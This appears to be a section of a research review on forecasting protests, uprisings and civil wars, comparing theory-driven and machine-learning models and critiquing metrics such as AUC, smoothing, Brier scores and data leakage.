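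Adding more cases creates other problems. Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, used computer simulations to show that QCA often needs large datasets to recover even a simple causal model, yet is highly sensitive to measurement error. Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, accepts the method for testing deterministic theories with error-free data, but doubts that many fields have either. Protest researchers don't have error-free data. Wang and colleagues found that most of the links in GDELT, a machine-coded dataset, don't lead to a real protest. Even a few false records can make a genuine sufficient condition look inconsistent, or hide the exceptions to a condition that isn't sufficient.

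### Combinations behind uprisings and civil wars

For uprisings against dictators, the best-supported combinations of factors make an uprising more likely but don't guarantee one. Albrecht and Koehler (2020), in *Revolutionary Mass Uprisings in Authoritarian Regimes*, compiled data on 79 uprisings in 165 autocracies since 1945. Four factors stood out: a long history of smaller protests, a personalist regime (one where an individual leader holds power rather than a party or the army), a long-serving leader, and recent uprisings in nearby countries. Albrecht and Koehler argue that uprisings build up to a breaking point and that a combination of these factors predicts them fairly well. Grievance-based explanations did less well, broadly in line with Chenoweth and Ulfelder's comparison of theories.

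They call their explanation probabilistic, and it has to be, because similar conditions don't always lead to an uprising. Tunisia's ruler had been in power for 23 years and Egypt's for 29 when uprisings removed them in 2011, but Equatorial Guinea's had ruled for 31 and faced no mass uprising. If the average autocracy in the data lasted 20 years, 79 uprisings would mean a risk of about 2.4% a year. A combination of conditions that quadrupled this risk would still be followed by a year without an uprising about nine times out of ten.

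Whether a factor raises or lowers the risk of protest can even depend on how researchers define it. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* reports that mass uprisings are less likely where the dictator personally controls the security forces, perhaps because people expect those forces to shoot. This need not contradict Albrecht and Koehler, since a leader can dominate a government without controlling its army. But a forecaster who only marked a regime as "personalist" would not know whether to raise or lower the risk estimate.

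Some of the strongest results concern armed conflict. Bara (2014), in *Incentives and opportunities*, used QCA on ethnic conflicts from 1990 to 2009 and found four combinations of eight conditions that accounted for almost two-thirds of outbreaks. Of the cases that fitted one of these combinations, 88% led to conflict. One combined a history of conflict with political exclusion, and another combined natural resources, exclusion and political instability. Grievance and opportunity therefore appear in the same combination, whereas older research treated them as rival explanations. Bara reports that the combinations also predicted well out of sample, which is stronger evidence than most studies offer. However, the comparison in which they beat a simple regression used the same cases from which they were derived.

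Frank (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Conflict Emergence*, a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, argues that looking for sufficient conditions for civil war is a mistake. Frank reasons that war harms both sides, so they should be able to settle without fighting if they know each other's strength and resolve. On this account, war breaks out because each side hides information and bluffs. If that is right, the deciding factor is a miscalculation particular to each case, and no list of observable conditions can guarantee a war. Among protests, the argument works best for uprisings, where, as Kuran showed, people conceal what they think, and is much weaker for union rallies, whose organisers want everyone to know their plans.

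Frank looks for typical pathways to civil war rather than sufficient conditions. He trained a random forest to recognise 58 outbreaks between 1989 and 2023 from ten indicators of grievance and opportunity. He then calculated how much each indicator contributed to the prediction for each war and grouped wars with similar profiles. This gave eight pathways, including economic crisis, ethnic exclusion and weak state capacity. Some wars fit their group loosely. Israel in 2023, a rich democracy, is grouped with Sierra Leone and Uganda. The grouping also used only the outbreaks, so, like a list of successful triggers, it can't show precision, meaning how often a given profile is followed by war.

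Another paper in the thesis predicts protest itself, defined as more than 25 protest events in a country in a year. A model built from structural conditions had an AUC of 0.91 on later years. But 79% of the country-years in the test met the definition, so a condition unrelated to protest would have been "sufficient" in about 79% of cases.

### How much evidence a convincing claim needs

Conditions have to be measured before the event, as one of Frank's examples shows. In a simple decision tree covering 5,547 country-years, only four had an economy that shrank by more than 48%. Three of those four also had deaths from fighting in neighbouring countries the year before, and civil war broke out in all three. The combination looks like a sufficient condition with a consistency of 1.00, but the economic figures are for the same year as the war, so a forecaster the previous December would not have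 seen the crash. Frank's economic-crisis group consists of Iraq in 1991, Rwanda in 1994 and Libya in 2011, and Frank notes that in Libya the turmoil itself caused most of the collapse.

Researchers also have to fix the definition of protest in advance, because it can decide whether the claim is true. Under ACLED's minimum of three people, almost any call to protest would be sufficient, since the organiser needs only two others to join. If a protest had to involve 1% of the population, hardly any call would be sufficient. The time window matters in the same way. In a city with a protest every week, every price rise is followed by a protest within a month, whether or not it caused one.

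Testing such conditions also takes many cases. If protest follows a supposedly sufficient condition in 14 new cases out of 14, the condition may still fail fairly often, since one that is followed by protest only 81% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Ruling out a 95% success rate by the same standard takes 59 successes without a failure. Necessary conditions need similar numbers. In the example with 60 uprisings, a condition that precedes 95% of uprisings would have about a 5% chance of preceding all 60.

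Albrecht and Koehler found only 79 uprisings since 1945. A researcher who used most of them to find a condition would have too few left to test it, and might wait decades for enough new ones. Claims about strictly necessary or sufficient conditions for uprisings are therefore almost untestable, even if the theory behind them is sensible.

Small, organised protests provide plenty of cases to study. A researcher could take every strike march that national unions call in ten countries over the next year. Before each date, the researcher would record the union's membership, its past turnout and how far wages had fallen behind prices, and publish a rule for predicting which calls will lead to a march. A march would count if a hand-coded catalogue recorded at least 100 people in the named city on the named day, and calls that led to no march would stay in the data. If 98 of every 100 calls the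 rule selected led to a march, the conditions would not be strictly sufficient, but a forecaster who gave each of those calls a 98% chance would have a Brier score of 0.02.

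## When theory and machine learning are compared directly, which forecasts better?

Even if a rule predicts which strike calls will lead to marches, simply counting how often each union's past calls succeeded might work just as well. The fairest way to judge theory is therefore to score theory-based and data-driven models on the same cases. Few researchers have done this for protest, though more have done it for civil war and other armed conflict.

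### Participation theory on Twitter

Theories of protest participation try to explain why one person joins a march while another with the same complaint stays home. Congyu Wu and Matthew Gerber's *Forecasting Civil Unrest Using Social Media and Protest Participation Theory* applied this kind of theory to forecasts of unrest during the Arab Spring, combining Twitter data with GDELT's event records. In a related project, described in the UVA School of Data Science's *Can Social Media Predict Mass Protest Movements?*, Wu and Robert Kubinec examined how grievances expressed on Twitter were connected to later outbreaks of protest. They used a large database of tweets by Arab users from the first six months of the uprisings, covering hundreds of protests.

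Twitter suits a theory of why individuals protest because it provides a daily record of what individuals write. The meta-analyses by van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears linked collective action to a sense of injustice, the belief that the group could succeed, and identification with the group. A researcher could count tweets that express each of these, such as anger at a police killing, a prediction that the government will back down, or "we" used to mean the protesters. A data-driven model would take every word in the tweets as input and might never separate anger from hope.

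It is hard to show that counts of angry and hopeful tweets improve forecasts. Both kinds of tweet multiply once people are in the streets, so in the first six months of the Arab Spring a model could do well just by detecting protest already under way. A count of tweets containing the word "protest", or a rule that tomorrow will be like today, could also do well. The results would support the theory only if its model beat both, preferably on days that followed a quiet spell. The choice of protest records also matters, because raw GDELT records are so unreliable that scoring a model against them could mark correct forecasts as wrong.

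### Structure, events and last year's uprisings

Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari made a fuller comparison, for countries and years. To test whether precipitants, such as a run of labour protests, improve on structural conditions, they ran the same algorithms on different sets of variables:

- The structure-only models used population, income per person, inflation, democracy, ethnic and religious diversity, and respect for human rights.
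- The structure-plus-events models added yearly ICEWS counts of many kinds of political event, to represent precipitants.
- The structure-plus-history models left out the event counts and instead added whether the country had had an armed or unarmed conflict the year before.

Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari counted an unarmed conflict in any year with an active, mainly nonviolent campaign that had at least 1,000 participants, lasted at least a week and demanded a fundamental change to the political order. About 6% of country-years had an unarmed conflict, and about 15% had an armed one. They trained eight algorithms, along with five ways of averaging them, on data from 1995 to 2008. They then used the data for each year from 2009 to 2012 to forecast the following year.

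Without last year's conflict as a predictor, the best models had an AUC of 0.978 for armed conflict, 0.829 for unarmed conflict and 0.921 for either. Adding event counts to structural conditions improved the forecasts, particularly for unarmed conflict. Models that included last year's conflict were among the strongest throughout. Without it, methods that use many decision trees came close to them for armed conflict but not for unarmed conflict. Last year's record therefore held information about unarmed conflict that neither structural conditions nor event counts replaced.

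Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari still prefer the models without last year's conflict. They point out that models relying on it often forecast onset badly and give researchers little to build a theory on. Both are good reasons, but no model in the study had both event counts and last year's conflict. The results therefore show that precipitants improve on structural conditions, but not whether they improve on a simple record of recent conflict.

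The forecasts also had an easier target than the start of a campaign, because a campaign counted in every year it was active. Iraq in 2011, for example, was a success for the armed-conflict model although the war there was already well known. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari report a gain for unarmed conflict of about 7% over Chenoweth and Ulfelder's best AUC, which was about 0.75. Some of that gain may come from the change of target, since Chenoweth and Ulfelder were forecasting the start of uprisings.

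It is also unclear what the algorithms learned. Population and religious diversity were among the most influential variables for unarmed conflict, and both barely change within a country from year to year. Large, religiously diverse societies may have more uprisings. Alternatively, these variables may let a flexible algorithm identify each country and memorise which ones had long campaigns. Logistic regression, the standard method in this field, is much worse at identifying individual countries because it gives each variable a single weight.

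Two results fit the fingerprint idea. With the same variables, the tree-based methods scored 12 to 26 points higher than logistic regression on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores the share of cases with the event, about 6% for unarmed conflict. Logistic regression did relatively well only when Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari gave it last year's conflict directly and asked it to forecast conflict of either kind. Leaving whole countries out of the training data would be a good way to test the idea.

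### What an AUC of 0.85 can hide

A model with a good AUC can still miss most uprisings, as the Arab Spring shows. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari list the 2011 probabilities for 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from their best model that doesn't use the previous year's conflict as a predictor. Seven of those countries had an unarmed uprising that year. A forecaster who warned of every country with a probability above 10% would have caught only Morocco's and Egypt's, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 29%.

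The AUC for these 17 countries, calculated from the published probabilities, is nevertheless 0.85. AUC depends only on how the countries are ranked, so Tunisia's 0.3% improves it by being higher than Oman's zero, even though 0.3% was far too low to serve as a warning. The Brier score is about 0.3, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every country a 50% chance but better than the 0.37 from giving every country the usual 6%.

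Some of the model's errors in other years depend on how researchers classify events. The model gave Egypt a 50.7% chance in 2012, and the dataset has no campaign there that year. But protests against the ruling military council continued, and Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari think they came at least very close to qualifying. The model also gave very low probabilities to Spain from 2010 to 2013, when the Basque separatist group ETA is coded in the dataset as having moved from mainly violent to mainly nonviolent methods, a change few forecasters would have thought of as an uprising.

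### A dispute over eleven civil wars

The most heated argument over theory is about civil war. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) asked whether theory makes forecasts more accurate. They had some reason to doubt it, because well-known theories of civil war had produced poor forecasts. Forecasters had also lost most of the detail a theory needs when they used event data. The ICEWS dataset has more than 300 categories of event, from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing, but researchers usually collapsed them into a few totals for conflict and cooperation.

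Theories of escalation treat civil war as the end of a process in which a government and its opponents respond to each other's moves. Blair and Sambanis used such theories to choose a small set of event variables for forecasting the onset of civil war. They reported AUCs of 0.82 for forecasts over the next month and 0.85 over the next six months, and up to 0.92 in other versions. In their tests, the escalation model beat four models that were more mechanical, and models that used structural conditions. They concluded that over short periods, information on how a conflict is developing can substitute for information about the country.

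Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reexamined Blair and Sambanis's analysis and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that the escalation model's lead depended entirely on smoothing the curves used to calculate the AUC. With the standard unsmoothed curves, and after corrections, several of the mechanical models did better than it.

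Beger and colleagues also found that Blair and Sambanis had set up two of the structural models incorrectly. Blair and Sambanis had followed good practice by publishing in advance a list of the 30 countries at highest risk in the first half of 2016. But according to Beger and colleagues, Blair and Sambanis then scored the forecasts by whether a country was at war, not by whether a war had started, which gives credit for every war already under way.

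Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, replied that the claim was false and that the criticisms were misguided or made no difference. They argued that the dispute depended entirely on whether to smooth, a choice they called subjective. They reported that their model did as well as or better than the alternatives on a range of measures. This is a weaker claim than their original one, that the model "consistently and sometimes dramatically outperforms" the alternatives.

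### What smoothing does

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. To draw the curve, a researcher ranks all cases from highest to lowest estimated risk and goes down the list, moving up a step for each onset and slightly to the right for each quiet case. A good model ranks the onsets near the top, so its curve climbs early and has a large area beneath it. Blair and Sambanis's test data contain 11 onsets, so the curve has 11 steps, each about nine percentage points high.

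Smoothing replaces the staircase with a curve that follows a formula. One common version assumes that the risk scores of the quiet cases and of the onsets both follow bell curves on some suitable scale. If the quiet cases have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, and the onsets have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, then

AUC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

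Suppose two invented models are each tested on 11 onsets. The uneven model ranks ten onsets above 90% of the quiet cases but the last above only 0.1%, because it gave that country one of its lowest risk scores. The steady model ranks every onset above 75% of the quiet cases. On the bell-curve scale, 90% corresponds to 1.28, 75% to 0.67 and 0.1% to −3.09. The uneven model therefore has a mean (m) of 0.88 and a standard deviation (s) of 1.26, while the steady model has an m of 0.67 and an s of 0.

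| Invented model | Unsmoothed AUC | Smoothed AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven: ten onsets at 90%, one at 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Steady: all 11 onsets at 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The uneven model comes out ahead without smoothing and behind with it. If it had ranked the last onset like the others, both its scores would have been 0.90. That one onset lowers its score by 8 points without smoothing and 19 points with it. The drop is larger with smoothing because a single extreme miss raises the formula's estimate of how widely the onsets' scores vary. Other ways of fitting the curve would give somewhat different figures.

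Both scores are legitimate. The unsmoothed AUC describes how well the model ranked the cases in the test, while the smoothed AUC estimates how well it would rank many more onsets if the bell-curve assumption held. With thousands of onsets, a researcher could check that assumption, and one unusual case would hardly affect either score. With only 11, the smoothed score depends heavily on the assumption, and the data can't show whether it is right. This is a good reason to report the unsmoothed AUC, or at least both.

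### Why eleven onsets could not settle it

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, independently reanalysed the test to see how much chance could have affected the result. They repeatedly drew new test sets at random from the original one and recalculated the AUC each time. The reported smoothed AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, so the model could plausibly be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

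They then compared the escalation model with each of the four mechanical models, using the smoothed curves that Blair and Sambanis preferred. The p-value is the chance of a lead at least this large if the two models were really equally good:

| Mechanical model | p-value |
|---|---|
| Quad, which sorts events into four broad classes | 0.26 |
| Goldstein, which scores events on a scale from conflict to cooperation | 0.14 |
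| CAMEO, which uses the coding scheme's own categories | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.25 |

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, and none of these p-values is close. Kapoor and Narayanan did not adjust for making four comparisons, which would have weakened the evidence further. So even with smoothing, the test did not show that escalation theory improves forecasts. The reversal without smoothing is only weak evidence that theory makes forecasts worse, because it rests on the same 11 wars.

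By a standard approximation, it would take about 250 onsets to narrow the interval around an AUC of 0.85 to 0.03 on either side, more than the 183 that Buhaug and colleagues counted in 46 years. Comparing two models on the same wars takes fewer, because chance affects both models similarly, but 11 onsets are still far too few to detect a modest difference. Tests on uprisings have the same problem. If about 6% of the country-years in Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's test had an unarmed campaign, their AUC of 0.829 is based on roughly 30 cases. The same approximation gives an interval of about 0.09 on either side, which includes Chenoweth and Ulfelder's 0.75. The true uncertainty is even larger, because the same campaign can be counted in several years.

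Chiba and Gleditsch's results make the claim about structure harder to accept. Their events-only model did much worse than the one with grievances and structural conditions, whereas Blair and Sambanis's event model beat the structural ones. Theory could explain the difference, since Chiba and Gleditsch used broad counts of physical conflict and Blair and Sambanis chose event types with escalation in mind. But the errors that Beger and colleagues report in two of the structural models are at least as likely an explanation.

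The two sides partly agree. Blair and Sambanis recommend treating the value of theory as a hypothesis to test. Beger and colleagues accept that theory can be important in predictive models and think machine learning is an effective way to test theories, but they object to setting up a contest between theory and machine learning.

### Machine learning has had inflated results too

Even if small theory-based models have not clearly beaten large statistical ones in forecasting civil war, that doesn't show that complexity improves forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil war that tested their models on separate data and shared everything needed to repeat the analysis. Four claimed that complex methods, such as random forests, beat logistic regression. All four had leakage, meaning their models used information that a forecaster could not have had or that gave away the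 answer.

In one paper, the researchers filled gaps using the training and test cases together, so the test cases influenced the data used to build the model. Two others reused a dataset with filled-in gaps in a way that caused the same kind of problem. In the last, some variables were close substitutes for civil war itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex methods did no better than logistic regression in three papers. In the other, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers.

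Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari found that tree-based methods beat logistic regression. They dropped cases with missing data, so the most common of these errors should not apply. Other protest researchers have made related errors. Siddiqui and Roy, for example, used hindsight to mark the "major event" days of the Bangladesh uprising.

A model with data leakage would probably beat a theory-based model without it, so a comparison between theory and machine learning is fair only if someone checks both models for leakage. The EMBERS team avoided the problem by issuing warnings before the protests took place, and Blair and Sambanis could have avoided it on a smaller scale with their list of 30 countries.

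### When past violence makes theory redundant

Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, compared theories of communal violence in West Africa. Communal violence is fighting between groups defined by an identity such as ethnicity or religion, without the state as a party. The best-known example is the clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria. The theories explain the violence mainly by either environmental conditions, such as drought and competition for land, or governance, such as local institutions that fail to settle disputes or favour one side.

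They divided the region into squares about 55 km across and the year into three-month seasons, and forecast whether communal violence would occur in each square. They developed a random forest on data from 2012 to 2019 and tested it on 2020, when about 6% of the squares had communal violence in any season. Every model included population density and the brightness of lights at night, a rough measure of wealth. They then added different groups of variables:

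- The environmental variables included rainfall, soil moisture, vegetation, farm production and surveys of food insecurity.
- The governance variables included features of the national regime, people's trust in local government and traditional leaders, and how remote a square was.
- The conflict variables measured current and past violence in and around each square.

Without the conflict variables, both theories improved the forecasts, and the environmental variables helped more. Once the model included past conflict, adding either theory's variables made no real difference. Random forests are partly random, so the same model's score varies slightly from run to run, and this variation was often larger than the gap between models with and without a theory's variables.

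Researchers often test a theory by adding its variables to a basic model and reporting how much the forecasts improve. Mittermaier and Gottwick's results show that this can easily exaggerate a theory's value if the basic model leaves out past conflict. This concern only partly applies to Buhaug and colleagues' civil war forecasts, which included whether a country was already at war, but it does apply to the improvement Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari got from event counts.

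Mittermaier and Gottwick prefer to judge theories by breaking down the full model's predictions with SHAP values, a version of the Shapley values that Redl and Hlatshwayo used for the IMF. Governance contributed significantly more than the environment by this measure, which reverses the ranking from adding variables to a model without past conflict. SHAP values also can't separate a cause of violence from one of its effects. Trust in local government and in traditional leaders had the largest influence among the governance variables at the start of 2020, but people may well have lost that trust because earlier attacks went unpunished.

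### Does past violence stand in for its causes?

Mittermaier and Gottwick explain the result by arguing that past conflict already measures the effect of drought and bad governance. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that violence breaks out in 20% of seasons in districts with failing pasture and in 2% of seasons elsewhere, and that half of all districts have failing pasture. A forecaster who knows nothing about the pasture can still learn a lot from how long a district has been quiet:

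| Seasons without violence | Chance that the pasture is failing | Forecast risk next season |
|---|---|---|
| None on record yet | 50% | 11% |
| 4 (one year) | 31% | 7.5% |
| 12 (three years) | 8% | 3.4% |
| 32 (eight years) | 0.2% | 2.0% |

After one quiet year, a pasture survey would be very useful because it would change the forecast from 7.5% to either 20% or 2%. After eight quiet years, the survey would almost always confirm what the forecaster already believed. Mittermaier and Gottwick also had eight years of data for developing their model.

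Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*. They argue that conflict causes further conflict through retaliation, bursts of fighting and short-term adaptation, and that slow-changing conditions have little to do with it. They found that models using only recent conflict matched or beat more complex ones in several countries, and that structural variables often added little or made forecasts worse.

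If past violence predicts future violence only because it reflects underlying causes, good enough data on those causes should be able to replace it. If violence itself causes more violence, even extensive data on rainfall or trust could not make up for missing records of recent attacks. The best evidence on this is in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, by Blattman, Dube and colleagues, which forecast violence in Colombia and Indonesia a year ahead using two decades of detailed violence records and hundreds of yearly risk factors. Detailed histories of different types of violence worked best, but rich social and economic data substituted for them well.

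That favours Mittermaier and Gottwick's explanation, at least for forecasts a year ahead in places with unusually good data. Feedback probably matters more over days and weeks. A protest in which police injure people can lead to another the next day, which no survey of living conditions could predict. Feedback would also explain why the previous year's conflict still helped Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari forecast uprisings. But they used only seven structural variables, far fewer than the hundreds of risk factors for Colombia and Indonesia, so the test was weak.

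### Places with no recent protest

Past protest can stand in for its causes only if the causes have existed for some time and people have felt free to act on them. Both conditions hold in a city where unions march every month, but neither held in East Germany in the summer of 1989. East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, so a model that used only past protest would have ranked it among the calmest places in Europe. The quiet reflected fear as well as contentment, and a forecaster could not distinguish the two using the protest record. In Brazil in June 2013, the fare rise was too new to have affected the record of past protests.

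Mittermaier and Gottwick accept the same limit for violence, noting that a model trained only on past conflict cannot foresee conflict where it erupts for the first time, though a broader model might pick up warning signs. Theory has the most room to help here, but there is little evidence yet that it does. Blattman and colleagues' models predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly despite unusually rich data. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's model missed Tunisia's uprising even though it included structural conditions and event counts. Mueller and Rauh's more useful forecasts for countries without recent violence came from news topics, not from a theory of conflict.

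The usual way of scoring would also make it hard to notice if theory did help. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 squares have violence next season, 50 with recent violence and ten without, which count as new outbreaks. A history-based model catches 40 of the 50 and two of the ten, for a recall of 70%. If adding theory raised the number of new outbreaks caught from two to four, overall recall would rise only to 73%, which could easily be mistaken for random variation. Recall for new outbreaks alone would rise from 20% to 40%.

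Separating the two groups would be simple with Mittermaier and Gottwick's data. They could score the model with and without the environmental and governance variables, using only squares with no communal violence for, say, two years. A protest forecaster could do the same with cities in ACLED's records. Large uprisings in quiet countries are too rare for such a test to be very informative, but there should be hundreds of onsets of smaller protests, many more than the 11 civil wars that Blair, Sambanis and their critics argued over.

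## Do models that combine theory, text and statistics do better?

Most forecasters use both theory and machine learning, an option left out of tests that compare one against the other. Forecasters can use theory to choose variables, as Buhaug and colleagues did when they measured inequality between ethnic groups because they thought shared grievances lead to war. They can also use it to shape the model, for example by letting anger in one state affect the forecast for another. Or they can use a text model to measure factors identified by a theory, such as anger, demands and calls to act, and a statistical model to estimate how much each one matters. EMBERS combined its models at a later stage, by fusing their warnings.

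A model that combines theory, text and statistics also has to predict protest better than a model based only on recent events. In Mittermaier and Gottwick's test in West Africa, data on recent events made the theory-based variables redundant.

### Seasons and headlines in Bolivia

Rodrigo Vargas Sainz and Christian Berón Curti tested a mixture of this kind in *From Seasonality to Semantics*. They used Bolivia's road agency data on the dates of roadblocks on six main routes, and about 387,000 headlines from a Bolivian news aggregator. More than 90% of the headlines didn't name the road, so they forecast only whether protesters would block at least one of the six routes on a given day. Protesters did so on 41% of the test days.

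Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool, estimates the weekly and yearly cycles of roadblocks. Language software gives each headline a relevance score, with reference values of 1 for a confirmed roadblock, 0.6 for an announced march or roadblock, 0.2 for a strike or union demand and 0 for anything else. It also turns each headline into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. The system averages these numbers over the day, weighting headlines by relevance. XGBoost, the tree-based method that Siddiqui and Roy used for Bangladesh, then turns the inputs into a probability.

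The two researchers compared seven versions of the system with four outside models on 1,762 days from August 2021 to June 2026. Each day they trained the models only on earlier data and forecast each of the next seven days. SARIMA, one of the outside models, uses only the past pattern of roadblocks, including recent days.

| Model | Brier score, 1 day ahead | Brier score, 7 days ahead | AUC, 1 day ahead | AUC, 7 days ahead |
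|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% chance every day | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Season | 0.247 | 0.258 | 0.628 | 0.604 |
| Number of articles | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.546 | 0.553 |
| Meaning of headlines | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.514 | 0.438 |
| Articles, relevance and meaning | 0.235 | 0.251 | 0.587 | 0.476 |
| Season, articles and relevance | 0.231 | 0.246 | 0.651 | 0.610 |
| Season, articles and meaning | 0.220 | 0.239 | 0.677 | 0.578 |
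| All four inputs | 0.221 | 0.240 | 0.671 | 0.584 |
| Logistic regression, all four inputs | 0.232 | 0.238 | 0.631 | 0.589 |
| LightGBM (another tree method), all four inputs | 0.230 | 0.260 | 0.680 | 0.598 |
| SARIMA | 0.223 | 0.252 | 0.704 | 0.606 |
| XGBoost with previous days' roadblocks | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.474 | 0.462 |

Adding news text clearly improved on the seasonal model. The version with season, articles and meaning had a Brier score 11% lower one day ahead, and its score was lower at all seven horizons. But the seasonal model was a weak baseline, since forecasting a 41% chance every day would have scored better. Compared with that fixed forecast, the gain was 9% one day ahead and only about 1% a week ahead.

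More than half of the total improvement came without using the meaning of the headlines. The Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.231 when the seasonal forecast also used the number of articles and their average relevance. Some of that drop may be due to XGBoost, which the season-only version did not use.

The meaning of the headlines was almost useless without the seasonal forecast. Adding the relevance score as a separate input alongside the meaning made little difference, probably because the score already determined how much weight each headline got. Compressing the 384 numbers to ten made the forecasts worse.

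Although SARIMA used no news, it ranked days better than the full four-input system one day ahead, and its Brier score was almost as good. But its probabilities were often too extreme, so it did much worse on the logarithmic score. From three days ahead, the full system had a significantly better Brier score than SARIMA. By then SARIMA did no better than a fixed 41% forecast, and logistic regression with the same four inputs did about as well as the full system.

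The forecasts would be useful to a transport company but far from decisive. With a warning whenever the forecast probability reached 39%, the best version caught 78% of roadblock days, and 51% of its warnings were correct. Warning of a roadblock every day would have been correct 41% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 60% increased the share of correct warnings to 66% but reduced the share of roadblock days caught to 20%.

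None of the seven versions included the previous days' roadblocks, so the study doesn't show whether news improves a forecast that already uses them. The only XGBoost model designed to use them had an AUC worse than guessing. SARIMA scored 0.704 from the same history, so the XGBoost model was probably set up incorrectly. A fairer test would add the news inputs to SARIMA's forecast.

### Grievances, announcements or roadblocks already under way

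The text signal mixes all three. Suppose a day has 180 headlines: five about confirmed roadblocks, five about announced ones, 20 about strikes or demands and 150 about other things. If each headline got the reference weight for its type, and the irrelevant ones got the 0.05 that the system assigns them, the five headlines about confirmed roadblocks would account for 26% of the day's average, more than the 20 about strikes or demands, which would account for 21%. Announced roadblocks would account for 15% and irrelevant news for 38%.

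The system's forecast for the week of 12 June 2026 suggests that existing roadblocks may matter a great deal. For two of those days, the seasonal model estimated the risk at 19% and 15%, while the version with news estimated it at above 70%. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti present this as a sign that news can reveal rising tension. But newspapers were already reporting that roadblocks had led to mass hotel cancellations, so the system may have detected a wave of roadblocks that also appeared in the road agency's records.

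The software also scored the sentiment of each headline, which is the closest it came to measuring anger, but none of the seven versions tests the effect of sentiment on its own. The obvious next step is to run the system separately on demands, announcements and confirmed roadblocks, since the classifier has already sorted the headlines. If demands alone improved on SARIMA, that would be good evidence that grievances help with forecasting.

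Existing evidence points more towards announcements. The Bolivian paper describes a test of predictors from theories of protest participation on tweets from Egypt during the Arab Spring. Only a rise in posts that explicitly anticipated future protests had significant support, and the general volume of political activity did not. In Bolivia, unrecorded local assemblies and union negotiations often come before a roadblock, so some of the preparation never reaches the news.

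### A neural network built around protest theory

Ertugrul, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Activism via attention*, used theory to choose the variables and help design their neural network, ActAttn. In the framework they started from, by the social psychologists Jacquelien van Stekelenburg and Bert Klandermans, people protest because of grievance, emotion, identification with a group, the belief that protest works, and contact with others who discuss the issue. ActAttn uses tweets and a few fixed features, such as population, to forecast whether each US state will have a protest one to three days ahead.

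The team measured the theory's factors mostly by counting words. They used dictionaries to identify anger and other emotions, and treated pronouns such as "we" and "they" as signs of identity and moral terms as signs of grievance. They used the numbers of tweets, replies and links to represent contact with others. The team did not directly measure the belief that protest works.

ActAttn summarises the recent tweets from each state as a list of numbers, then combines the state's own summary with the summaries from all the states:

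combined signal = a × (own state) + b × (weighted average of all states)

The weights a and b add up to 1, and the network learns them along with the weight of each state in the average. In one forecast for Texas, a was 0.46 and b was 0.54, so national discussion counted slightly more than local discussion.

Ertugrul and colleagues tested ActAttn on three waves of protest. One followed a deadly attack on counter-protesters at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in August 2017. The other two, in August and November 2014, followed the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, and the decision not to indict the officer. They trained the network on about the first two weeks of each wave and tested it on the last five days:

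| Wave | Protests in the test | ActAttn's AUC | Best AUC among the outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlottesville, 2017 | 9 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Ferguson, August 2014 | 27 | 0.822 | 0.805 |
| Ferguson, November 2014 | 22 | 0.853 | 0.839 |

ActAttn's lead is consistent but small. With only nine protests, moving one from the middle of the ranking to the top would raise the AUC by about 0.06, more than twice its lead for Charlottesville. The team also reported each wave's results using the number of days of tweets that scored best on the test days. None of the models used each state's record of recent protests, which would have been the natural baseline.

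Of the theory-based measures, the number of tweets and the amount of anger were useful in all three waves, but the moral dictionary failed to capture grievance. Its words about impurity, for example, mostly picked up people saying they were "sick of" police killings. After reading the tweets, the team suggested that words such as "no" and "never" might measure grievance instead. The idea is reasonable, but the team proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on another wave.

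The study's best evidence for theory is that adding the 100 most distinctive hashtags made the forecasts worse in every wave. For Charlottesville, AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.814. This fits the argument that theory helps most when there are few cases to learn from. However, the team didn't test how removing the theory's variables affected accuracy, so anger may add little to a simple count of tweets.

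ActAttn also couldn't have forecast the start of these waves. The data for August 2014 begin on the day of Brown's death, and the researchers collected tweets using keywords that became popular during the protests.

### What an interpretable model explains

Ertugrul and colleagues present ActAttn as interpretable, meaning that researchers can see which variables and places it relied on. They compared variables by the average size of the network's weights, ignoring whether each weight was positive or negative. A large weight on anger therefore doesn't show whether more anger raised or lowered the forecast.

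Knowing the direction would still not establish a cause. A march on Monday can make people angry on Twitter that evening and lead to another march on Tuesday, so anger could predict protest without causing it. The weights on places don't establish causes either. Virginia was the most important state for forecasting protests after Charlottesville, which makes sense because Charlottesville is in Virginia. But people in other states were probably reacting to the attack and the news coverage, not just to Virginians' tweets.

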